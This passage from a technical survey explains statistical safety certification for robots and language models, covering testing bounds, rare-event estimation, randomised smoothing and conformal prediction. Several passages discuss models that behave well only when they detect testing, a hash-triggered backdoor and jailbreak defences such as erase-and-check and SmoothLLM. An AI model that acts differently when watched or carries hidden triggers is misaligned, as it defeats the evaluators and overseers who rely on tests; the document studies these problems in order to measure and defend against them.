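Some bounds are uninformative even when the model is right and has few dimensions. Engineers often model disturbances with a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. A gust more than six standard deviations from the average has a probability of about two in a billion per step. At ten steps per second, a robot will meet one about every 19 months on average. If such a gust always knocks it over, the probability that it eventually falls is 1, and no certificate can prove a bound below 1. Badings and colleagues avoid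 the problem by assuming that disturbances can't exceed a fixed size, which may not be true of wind.

Long operation has a similar effect even without extreme events. The reach-avoid guarantees have no time limit, but each covers only a single run, however long it takes. A delivery robot makes many runs. If each trip has a risk of at most 0.0012, the bound for a thousand trips is 1 − 0.9988^1000, or about 70%, which is close to the true figure of about 67%. For a system that never stops, engineers can choose a finite period of T steps and let the expected value of V rise by up to a small amount *b* per step. The risk over that period is then at most V(start) + bT, which is useful only while *b* is small compared with 1/T.

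Perception is harder to include. The controllers that Žikelić and colleagues certify receive the exact state of the system, whereas a real robot has to infer it from camera images. A complete model would have to specify the probability of every possible image in every state. Engineers can avoid this by treating perception as a source of error with a known rate. Suppose the robot collides in 1% of encounters when it has noticed the person and in 30% when it hasn't. If it overlooks 2% of people, *q* is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0158, and the bound *q*/9 is 0.0018 per trip, within the limit of 0.002. If it overlooks 5%, the bound is 0.0027, which exceeds the limit. The bound stays within the limit only if the robot overlooks no more than about 2.7% of people, and engineers have to measure that rate by testing the camera system on real people.

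## Bounds from random testing, and failures too rare to sample

Engineers have to test the delivery robot's camera system to find out how often it misses people. If it detects everyone in *n* tests, it may still miss the next person, but the test results put an upper bound on how often this happens.

### Bounds from a clean record

Suppose each test fails with probability *p*, whatever happens in the other tests. The probability that *n* tests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. It equals 5% when

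p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate is higher than this, a clean record has a probability below 5%. Testers who report this value as an upper bound are therefore wrong at most 5% of the time, which makes it a 95% confidence bound. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For the camera system, 110 encounters without an oversight are enough for a bound of 2.7%, the highest rate that the robot's limit allows.

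The calculation doesn't depend on how the system works. A network with a trillion parameters needs no more tests than a robot with four states, and the testers don't have to see the network's weights. Statistical bounds are therefore available for systems far too large for the proofs described so far.

Establishing a low bound by testing takes many trials, however. Two short calculations with a supermartingale certificate were enough to prove that the robot's collision risk is at most 0.0012 per trip, given the world model. To get the same bound from testing, with 95% confidence, engineers need 2,495 trips without a collision. The robot would probably fail this test even though its true rate, 1/901 or about 0.00111, is within the bound, because it has only about a 6% chance of completing that many trips without a collision.

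### Bounds after failures

In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a bound that allows for failures during the test. After *x* failures in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing from k = 0 to k = x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* tests fail, so the left side is the probability of at most *x* failures when the true rate is *p*. With x = 0, only one term remains and the bound is the same as before. The table gives rounded values.

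| Collisions during the test | 95% upper bound | Trips needed for a bound of 0.0012 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,495 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 3,950 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 5,240 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 6,460 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 14,130 |

Some researchers use a two-sided version, which also gives a lower bound and splits the 5% between the two. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this, so its upper bound after n tests with no failures is about 3.7/n.

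A good robot is more likely to pass a longer test that permits some collisions. The length needed depends on the gap between the robot's true collision rate and the limit. Engineers need about 17,000 trips to give the robot a 90% chance of passing with a limit of 0.002, and about 1.2 million with a limit of 0.0012.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the testers chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose instead that they plan 2,495 trips but move down the table whenever the robot has had too many collisions to pass the current row. After one collision they extend the test to 3,950 trips, after two to 5,240, and so on. Each row has a 5% error rate by itself, but a bad robot now gets several chances to pass. If its true collision rate is just above 0.0012, it has about an 11% chance of passing in one of the first four rows, and further extensions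 raise that chance.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trips in advance and keep to it. Testers who want to check the results four times can instead divide the 5% error allowance by four and use a confidence level of 98.75% for each check. To pass at the first check, they then need about 3,650 trips without a failure.

Sequential methods, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let testers stop whenever they like. A modern version uses the same imaginary bets as the monitor for the hill-climbing robot. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the collision rate is 0.0012 or more. Each safe trip increases the wealth by about 0.06%, and each collision halves it. If the claim is true, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every trip and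 certify the robot as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Without collisions, this takes 4,989 trips, twice as many as the fixed test, and each collision adds about 1,150 trips.

Choosing among several systems causes a similar problem, because the best result out of many may be luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this for prompts that tell a language model to block malicious requests. Its method tests N candidate prompts on the same malicious examples and divides the permitted error by N. With 20 candidates and a total error of 5%, a prompt with no failures in n tests gets a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n. This corrects for the choice of prompt but not for stopping early.

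### Failure rates too low to test

In aviation, a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want to apply this standard to AI systems. To establish it by testing at 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand machines running continuously.

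Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that such figures make it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They calculated that if all we know about a system is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing.

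Cars have a less demanding target, but it is still hard to test. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and the developers couldn't change the software during that time without starting the test again.

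### What the bound assumes

The formula treats each test as an independent draw from the situations the system will meet, but trips on the same day are not independent. Suppose the robot never collides on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day a trade fair fills the building and half its trips end in a collision. Its average collision rate is 0.005. If engineers run 2,495 trips over five randomly chosen days, they have a 95% chance of seeing only ordinary days and certifying a rate of at most 0.0012. If they spread the trips at random over many years, the chance of seeing no collisions would be about four in a million.

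The system must also stay the same after the test. For language models, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states that the weights, the method of choosing words, the system prompt and the distribution of users' prompts must remain unchanged between certification and use. A company that updates its model every few weeks would need a new test after each update.

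A change in the inputs alone can greatly affect a model's error rate. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that state how confident they are and pass a question to someone else when their confidence is below a threshold. The researchers chose thresholds on one set of questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 20%, and applied them to another set. Llama 3.1-8B was wrong on roughly half the questions it answered, about 30 percentage points above the limit. Its threshold had no certificate even for the original questions, so this experiment measures the effect of the shift, not how often a valid certificate fails. When the researchers required a certificate, only two of the models got one on the original questions, and none did when the limit was 10%.

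An adversary changes the inputs on purpose. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one message in a billion. Random testing would almost never find that message, and the bound on the average failure rate could still be correct. But someone who discovers the message can send it every day and publish it for others to use.

Random testing can also mislead engineers if the system can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then. A robot with such a controller could make any number of test trips without a collision, and the engineers' bound would be correct for tests but wouldn't apply to ordinary use. More tests of the same kind can't solve this problem. The testers would have to make test conditions indistinguishable from real ones, or find evidence that doesn't come from watching the system's behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks that mislead formal verifiers in a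 similar way.

### Certificates for image recognition

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) include attacks in the test in *PROSAC*. They call a model (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a statistical test that attacks succeed on at most a share α of inputs, where the test has a probability below ζ of approving an unsafe model. The tester attacks a random calibration set of inputs and searches for the most effective attack settings. In their experiments, vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets, an older type of image network, and larger models were more robust than smaller ones. The bound applies only to the attacks in the test, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

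Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, certify YOLO, a widely used family of networks that find objects in images. They ask how often a small random disturbance makes an object disappear from the results. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the network on random disturbances of an image and estimate a region that contains nearly all the resulting outputs.
2. Prove that for every output in this region, YOLO's final selection step keeps a correct box around the object.
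3. If the proof fails, use further samples to cut out parts of the region that the network is unlikely to reach, and try again.

With 37,000 samples, Liu and colleagues can certify with 98% confidence that the chance of losing an object is at most 2%. Two earlier methods would need more than 11 million and more than 100 million samples for the same guarantee. These comparisons make the method look more efficient than it is, because by the rule for clean records, 194 random disturbances without a miss are enough to support the same guarantee for a single object. The method uses the extra samples to construct the region of outputs, which engineers can also check for other errors, such as detections of objects that aren't there.

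The 2% and the 98% apply to one object in one image, and to a chosen distribution of disturbances. In the main experiments, the disturbances were uniform noise of at most 1 or 2 steps out of 255 per colour value. For a robot that meets thousands of people, a 2% chance of overlooking each one is high.

Levy and Perl propose a much less ambitious guarantee, which they want regulators to use. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then uses two sampling tools to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The first, RoMA, disturbs an image many times and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after rescaling, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an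 error. The second, gRoMA, averages these results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose the scores for 1,000 disturbed images average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error requires a score above 0.5. That threshold is eight standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ of exceeding it. Counting errors among the 1,000 images could support a bound no lower than 0.003. The much smaller figure comes from assuming that the normal curve still fits at scores far higher than any in the sample, where the data can't confirm it.

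Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact probability for the small ACAS Xu networks. For language models, random typing errors often produce scores that aren't normally distributed, which invalidates the formal guarantee. The estimates were still accurate in two cases where researchers could count every possibility. Agreement to within 1% is useful when a network fails on 5% of inputs, but it isn't evidence that RoMA would be accurate for a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which is ten million times smaller than that 1% margin.

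The margin for sampling error is another obstacle. gRoMA calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't take into account that failures are rare, so a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate the required number in advance, but don't give it. Their case study of an automatic braking system describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. The proposal would still be useful for targets such as one in a thousand, because regulators would have to state which failure rate they accept.

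### Certificates for language models

Certifying a language model over many prompts requires a distribution to draw them from. *Lumos* (2025) describes how to write these distributions as short programs. In a test for bias, for example, the program takes two prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race and adds the same randomly chosen opening to both. A separate model then judges whether the two answers are equivalent. Each pair gives one yes-or-no result, so the Clopper-Pearson formula can be applied.

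*BEAVER* (2025) combines random testing with calculation. For each prompt, the method computes guaranteed limits on the probability of a risky answer without sampling any answers. The researchers then drew 300 random prompts for each task and applied the Clopper-Pearson formula to the share that were risky. In a privacy task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of five models. Showing that a model is often unsafe takes far fewer samples than showing that it is nearly always safe. Even if none of the 300 prompts had been risky, the upper bound on the share of risky prompts would still have been about 1%.

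The prompts sampled in this experiment pair ordinary requests with hostile instructions from a prepared collection, so the 42% applies to prompts of that kind. Converting it into a rate for ordinary users would require knowing how often they send such prompts.

Nazeri and colleagues study one prompt at a time. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. With only 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output per experiment, the samples contained no harmful answers, and the upper bounds on the probability of one lay between 0.04 and 0.28. A bound of 0.264 corresponds to only 12 answers, all harmless.

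Their main contribution is a better lower bound on the risk of a harmful answer. The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. The program explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true risk, since missed answers would only add to it. The highest of these lower bounds was about one in a million. A developer can use such a bound to show that a model violates a strict limit, but not that it satisfies one.

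All these certificates depend on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. If a judging model misses half of all harmful answers, a bound of 0.001 on the rate of flagged answers allows a true harmful rate of 0.002. According to *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* (ICLR 2026), developers often use inferred feedback or learned evaluators in place of direct evidence, which can make the data dependent in ways that the statistics don't allow for. A system may then appear certified while it violates its safety constraints. For example, if developers train a model until a particular judge approves of its answers, the remaining harmful answers will tend to be those the judge misses.

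Sampling large models also takes a lot of computation. The experiments in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a method based on random noise and took a million samples for each of 50 prompts. The certificates required about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Even a million samples without a failure only bound the failure rate at three in a million, and a popular model answers billions of queries a day.

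### Making failures more common and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets a tester estimate lower failure probabilities with the same number of samples. The tester simulates a version of the system that fails more often and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

For the delivery robot, suppose the simulation raises the probability of meeting a person from 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability of a collision in each encounter from 0.01 to 0.5. A third of simulated trips then end in a collision. A trip that goes straight from Clear to Near to Collision has a probability of 0.25 in the simulation but only 0.001 in the original model, so it counts as 0.001/0.25 = 0.004 of a collision. Longer trips that end in a collision are weighted the same way, and safe trips count as zero. The average weight per trip converges to the true risk of 1/901. To get a typical error of 10%, a tester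 needs about 240 trips from the altered simulation, compared with 90,000 from the original model.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many runs, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low. Suppose the robot can also fall down a staircase, with a probability of 0.005 per trip, but the altered simulation steers it away from the stairs so that it falls only once in a million trips. A tester who runs 1,000 trips will almost certainly see no falls and estimate the total risk at about 0.001 instead of 0.006. In the rare run that includes a fall, that trip has a weight of 5,000, which makes the estimate far too high and offsets the low estimates in the average.

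*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models. The researchers first asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. When Llama 3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

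The researchers estimated these small probabilities by altering each model to give harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They found that harmless-looking changes in a question's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

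Most of the estimates agreed with the results of the 10,000 ordinary attempts. This check works only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, since rarer answers seldom appear in that many attempts. In principle, a limit on the weights could turn the estimate into a bound. Angell and colleagues mix the altered model with the original one, which limits the weights, but the limit grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With equal shares of both models, each token can double the weight, so an answer of 100 tokens could have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is too large to give a useful bound.

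Another technique splits a rare event into stages. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ may consist of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and a tester can estimate each step from a moderate number of samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The errors also multiply, so if each of the eight estimates is 20% too low, the final figure is about a sixth of the true value.

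### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

After testing only a thousand queries, a developer may also want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Most queries that don't produce the behaviour in testing still have a small probability of doing so, and these probabilities are more informative than a list of passes.

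The largest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions.

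The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. To save computing time, most tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text or keyword, which only approximates the probability that it would give useful instructions. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of forecasts for the single worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

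Forecasts within a factor of ten are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a third of the forecasts for the worst query were too low, and the method doesn't limit how far too low a forecast can be. It also can't account for a separate group of queries with a different pattern. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply, a test set of 900 will probably include no such queries, and the ten highest values won't reveal that they exist. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution.

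### Estimates from a network's internal workings

Importance sampling works only if the tester can find some failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods without this requirement. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to predict AI systems' behaviour from their internal structure.

They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight simple distributions of random input text. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, for tokens where this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few to expect even one occurrence by ordinary sampling. To find the correct answers, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even this gives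 only about four occurrences of a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the answers for the rarest tokens are rough.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. For importance sampling, they changed the input distribution to favour texts that make the target token more likely. Activation extrapolation instead uses the network's internal activations. Its best version splits the last layer's activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. The first part from any run can then be combined with the second part from any other, so 65,000 real runs give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these combinations that produce the target token, which can be above zero even if no real run produced it.

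Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer estimating an unknown risk may have no known probabilities to fit such a formula to.

They remain interested in activation extrapolation because searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, but anyone who understands the function can treat the bits as random and estimate the string's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

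This kind of reasoning is called a heuristic argument. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, then all at the Alignment Research Center, proposed basing such arguments on a presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, then revising the estimate. Suppose the robot has a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses one person in 100. The first estimate is that both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Then an engineer notices that 1% of encounters take place in thick smoke, where each sensor misses half of all people. Smoke alone makes both fail about once in 400 encounters, which is 25 times the first estimate.

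The revised figure may be wrong too, because the sensors could share other unnoticed weaknesses. Unlike a proof, which has to rule out every such connection, a heuristic argument includes only the known ones. Its result can therefore be too high or too low, and has no confidence level. The estimate that Gross and colleagues suggest for larger models, in place of a compact proof, has the same limitations.

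In 2025 the centre adopted a more specific goal, which Neyman described in a progress report on competing with sampling. The goal is for heuristic estimates, derived from a network's structure, to be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. This would make the estimates easier to judge, because researchers can compare them with sampling on ordinary quantities, such as a network's average output, where sampling works well. Success there would be encouraging but wouldn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate for rare failures, where sampling can't check them.

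The centre cares about rare failures mainly because a model might behave well only when it recognises a training environment. Wu and Hilton suggest defining an input distribution broad enough to include anything the model could meet in use, even if most of those inputs have only a tiny probability. Estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour over this distribution might reveal such a model without anyone finding the input that triggers the behaviour. The estimate would need careful interpretation. If a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of a message matches a secret string, the correct probability for random messages is 2⁻²⁵⁶, but a person who knows the right message can trigger the failure at will.

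## Bounds from added noise, calibration data and training data

A bound on the average failure rate does not protect against an attacker who searches for failures. Randomised smoothing uses random sampling and can support a guarantee against every possible attacker for small changes to an input, if the developer is willing to change the classifier. It only requires running the network, so it works on networks too large for formal verifiers. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO object detector.

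### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the technique its standard form. Take any image classifier f and add random noise to the image, drawn separately for each colour value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f gives most often over all such noisy copies. If the most common class has probability pA and the runner-up has pB, then g returns the same class for every image within a distance of

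R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. All we know about f is that it labels 90% of the original cloud A. The worst case, in which f labels the fewest shifted copies A, is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with B on the far side. Since 90% of the original cloud is on A's side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the original centre. A shift of σ leaves the new centre 0.28σ short of the boundary, so f still labels 61% of the copies A. A keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, at a shift of 1.28σ = 0.64. Cohen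 and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is valid if pA and pB are all that is known about f.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The random noise drawn during certification has a 0.1% chance of producing a bound that is too high. If the bound is correct, no change shorter than R alters g's answer, even if an attacker chooses it.

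The number of samples limits the radius. Suppose all 100,000 copies get label A. The lower bound on pA is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives R = 3.81σ. The true radius may be far larger, but certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous copies. With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is 0.95. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports tests on handwritten digits in which the best method at this noise level certified 96.9% of images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

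The certificate covers g but not f. Liu and colleagues stress this when they contrast smoothing with their own method, which leaves the detector unchanged. Running f alone gives a robot no protection, so it has to take a vote on every image. The classifier abstained when the vote was too close to call, which happened on 12% of the ImageNet test images with 100 copies per image and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause an abstention by pushing the vote towards a tie, which doesn't violate the guarantee. This lets the attacker halt any robot that stops whenever the classifier abstains.

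### Certified accuracy for images and text

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% for r = 0.5, 37% for r = 1 and 12% for r = 3. These distances are small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by one step out of 255 gives a distance of 1.5.

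Better ways of handling the noise have since improved these figures. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each image before giving it to a ready-made classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet images for r = 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on this method and uses a classifier that labels 88.6% of ordinary images correctly. Voting over five denoised versions instead of using one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

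Methods for text hide or replace words at random, because words have no colour values to add noise to. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proved a guarantee for hiding image pixels at random in 2020, and Jiehang Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2021. Suppose a classifier labels many copies of a 100-word message, each showing only ten randomly chosen words, and 95% of the copies get the right label. An attacker who replaces five words affects only the 42% of copies that show at least one of them, so the right label keeps at least 53% of the votes. Replacing seven words would affect more than half the copies, so even a unanimous vote couldn't support a certificate.

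People who attack chatbots usually add text to a harmful request instead of replacing it. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on every version with up to *d* tokens cut from the end. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has appended at most *d* tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so erase-and-check detects such disguised requests at least as often as the filter detects plain ones. However, innocent prompts are more likely to be blocked by mistake, because the filter checks many versions of each.

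SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues published in the same year, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model complies. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough characters change. This assumption is plausible for attacks made of meaningless strings, but a persuasive request in ordinary English can still work after many characters change.

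### Conformal prediction

Smoothing certifies that an answer is stable, which doesn't make it correct. Conformal prediction instead attaches a margin of error, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose the robot estimates how far away a person is, and its engineers want a margin that is wide enough 95% of the time:

1. They record 99 encounters that played no part in training and measure the true distance in each.
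2. For each encounter they calculate a score, here the size of the robot's error.
3. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, say 0.4 metres.
4. In use, the robot reports its estimate plus or minus 0.4 metres.

With *n* scores and a permitted miss rate of α, the rule selects the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The proof requires the encounters to be exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent encounters from a fixed distribution meet this condition. If the next encounter's error is ranked with the 99 recorded ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how accurate it is, although a poor network gets a wide margin.

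This 95% is a probability over the calibration data and the new encounter together. Once the engineers have collected their 99 scores, the robot's actual coverage is fixed, and it may be below 95%. For continuous scores from independent encounters, it has about a 2.5% chance of being below 90%. With more scores, actual coverage tends to be closer to 95%. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) cites a bound of 1/(2√(t + 1)) + 1/t on the average gap between actual and intended coverage at the t-th case. The bound is about six percentage points for the 100th case and half a point for the 10,000th.

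Coverage can average 95% and still be much lower for one group. If 5% of the people the robot meets are children, a margin that covers 99% of adults and only 20% of children covers about 95% of people overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for children, which takes at least 19 encounters with children for a 95% guarantee, but they can't do this for every possible kind of person. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for continuous data and without further assumptions, a method that guarantees coverage at every individual input must give infinitely wide margins.

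Language models need a different score because an answer isn't a number. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) remove the least certain claims from a model's answer until everything left is correct with a chosen probability. They report that their method keeps most of the text with guarantees of 80% to 90%. Allen Ren and colleagues (2023) use conformal prediction for robots that plan with a language model. The model scores several possible actions, and if the conformal set contains more than one, the robot asks a person which to take. Like Llama 3.1-8B's confidence threshold, both methods can fail when later cases differ from the calibration cases.

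### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from misses to other kinds of loss. Suppose the robot's camera system has a sensitivity setting, and the loss for an image is the share of people it overlooks. Raising the sensitivity can only lower this loss, at the cost of more false alarms. The engineers choose the lowest sensitivity for which

(total loss on the calibration images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

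The added 1 stands for the worst possible result on the next image. Exchangeability again implies that the expected loss on that image is at most α.

The robot's collision limit allows it to overlook at most 2.7% of people. Under this rule, 37 one-person images with nobody overlooked would be enough, compared with 110 for the 95% confidence bound from plain testing. The guarantee is weaker, however, because 2.7% limits the average miss rate over many repetitions of the calibration. A manufacturer that calibrates each of a thousand robots separately might reasonably rely on this average, but a building owner with only one robot may have one whose miss rate is well above 2.7%.

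### Coverage when the data shift

Exchangeability fails when conditions change, for example when the building gets new lighting. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that makes no assumption about where the data come from. In the version that Gui and colleagues analyse, the margin q changes after every case:

new q = q + η(e − α)

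Here e is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.02, each miss widens the robot's margin by 1.9 centimetres and each success narrows it by 1 millimetre.

If errors never exceed 2 metres, the margin can't move far outside the range from 0 to 2 metres, because a margin above 2 metres always succeeds and then shrinks, while a negative one always misses and then grows. The increases and decreases must therefore nearly cancel out, which requires about 19 successes for every miss. More exactly, the number of misses in T encounters differs from αT by at most (2 + η)/η, or 101. The miss rate must therefore be within about one percentage point of 5% after 10,000 encounters, but it could be anything after 100.

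The guarantee covers only the average over time, so misses can cluster. If the margin has shrunk to almost nothing when conditions change, the robot could miss about a hundred times in a row before the margin is wide enough. The robot also needs the true distance after each estimate. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès addressed the clustering with bounds for shorter periods. Their method doesn't require the size of the shift in advance, but turning its bounds into statements about coverage requires assuming that coverage varies smoothly with the method's settings.

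Protection against shifts can make the margin worse when no shift occurs. Even with a perfectly calibrated margin, the number of misses over 10,000 cases typically varies by about 22 either way by chance. An algorithm that must keep the miss rate closer to 5% than this has to widen or narrow a margin that was already right. Gui and colleagues require the average miss rate after T cases to be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target, and count how often the algorithm's hits and misses differ from those of an ideal predictor. The smallest total that any algorithm can guarantee grows like √T for β up to 1/2, which is no worse than ordinary conformal prediction, and like T^β for larger β. They reach this minimum by running ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the average miss rate is about to leave the permitted range.

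### Bounds from the training data itself

Conformal prediction needs data that wasn't used in training. A generalisation bound instead uses a model's error on the training data to limit its error on new data. This is hard because training selects the model for fitting those examples, so its low error on them may be partly luck. Dividing the permitted error equally among the candidates, as with the 20 prompts, doesn't work for a network because it has far too many possible settings.

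Compression bounds use unequal shares. The developer fixes a coding scheme before seeing the data, and a model whose description takes C bits gets a share of 2^(−C). The shares add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. For errors between 0 and 1 and *m* independent training examples, the following then holds for all models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data:

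true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this to a random choice among models. The developer sets a prior distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces a distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P replaces C ln 2 and measures how far training moved from the prior.

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees no better performance than random guessing. With 300,000 examples and a million-bit description, the square root above is 1.07. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, even if the model makes no mistakes in practice.

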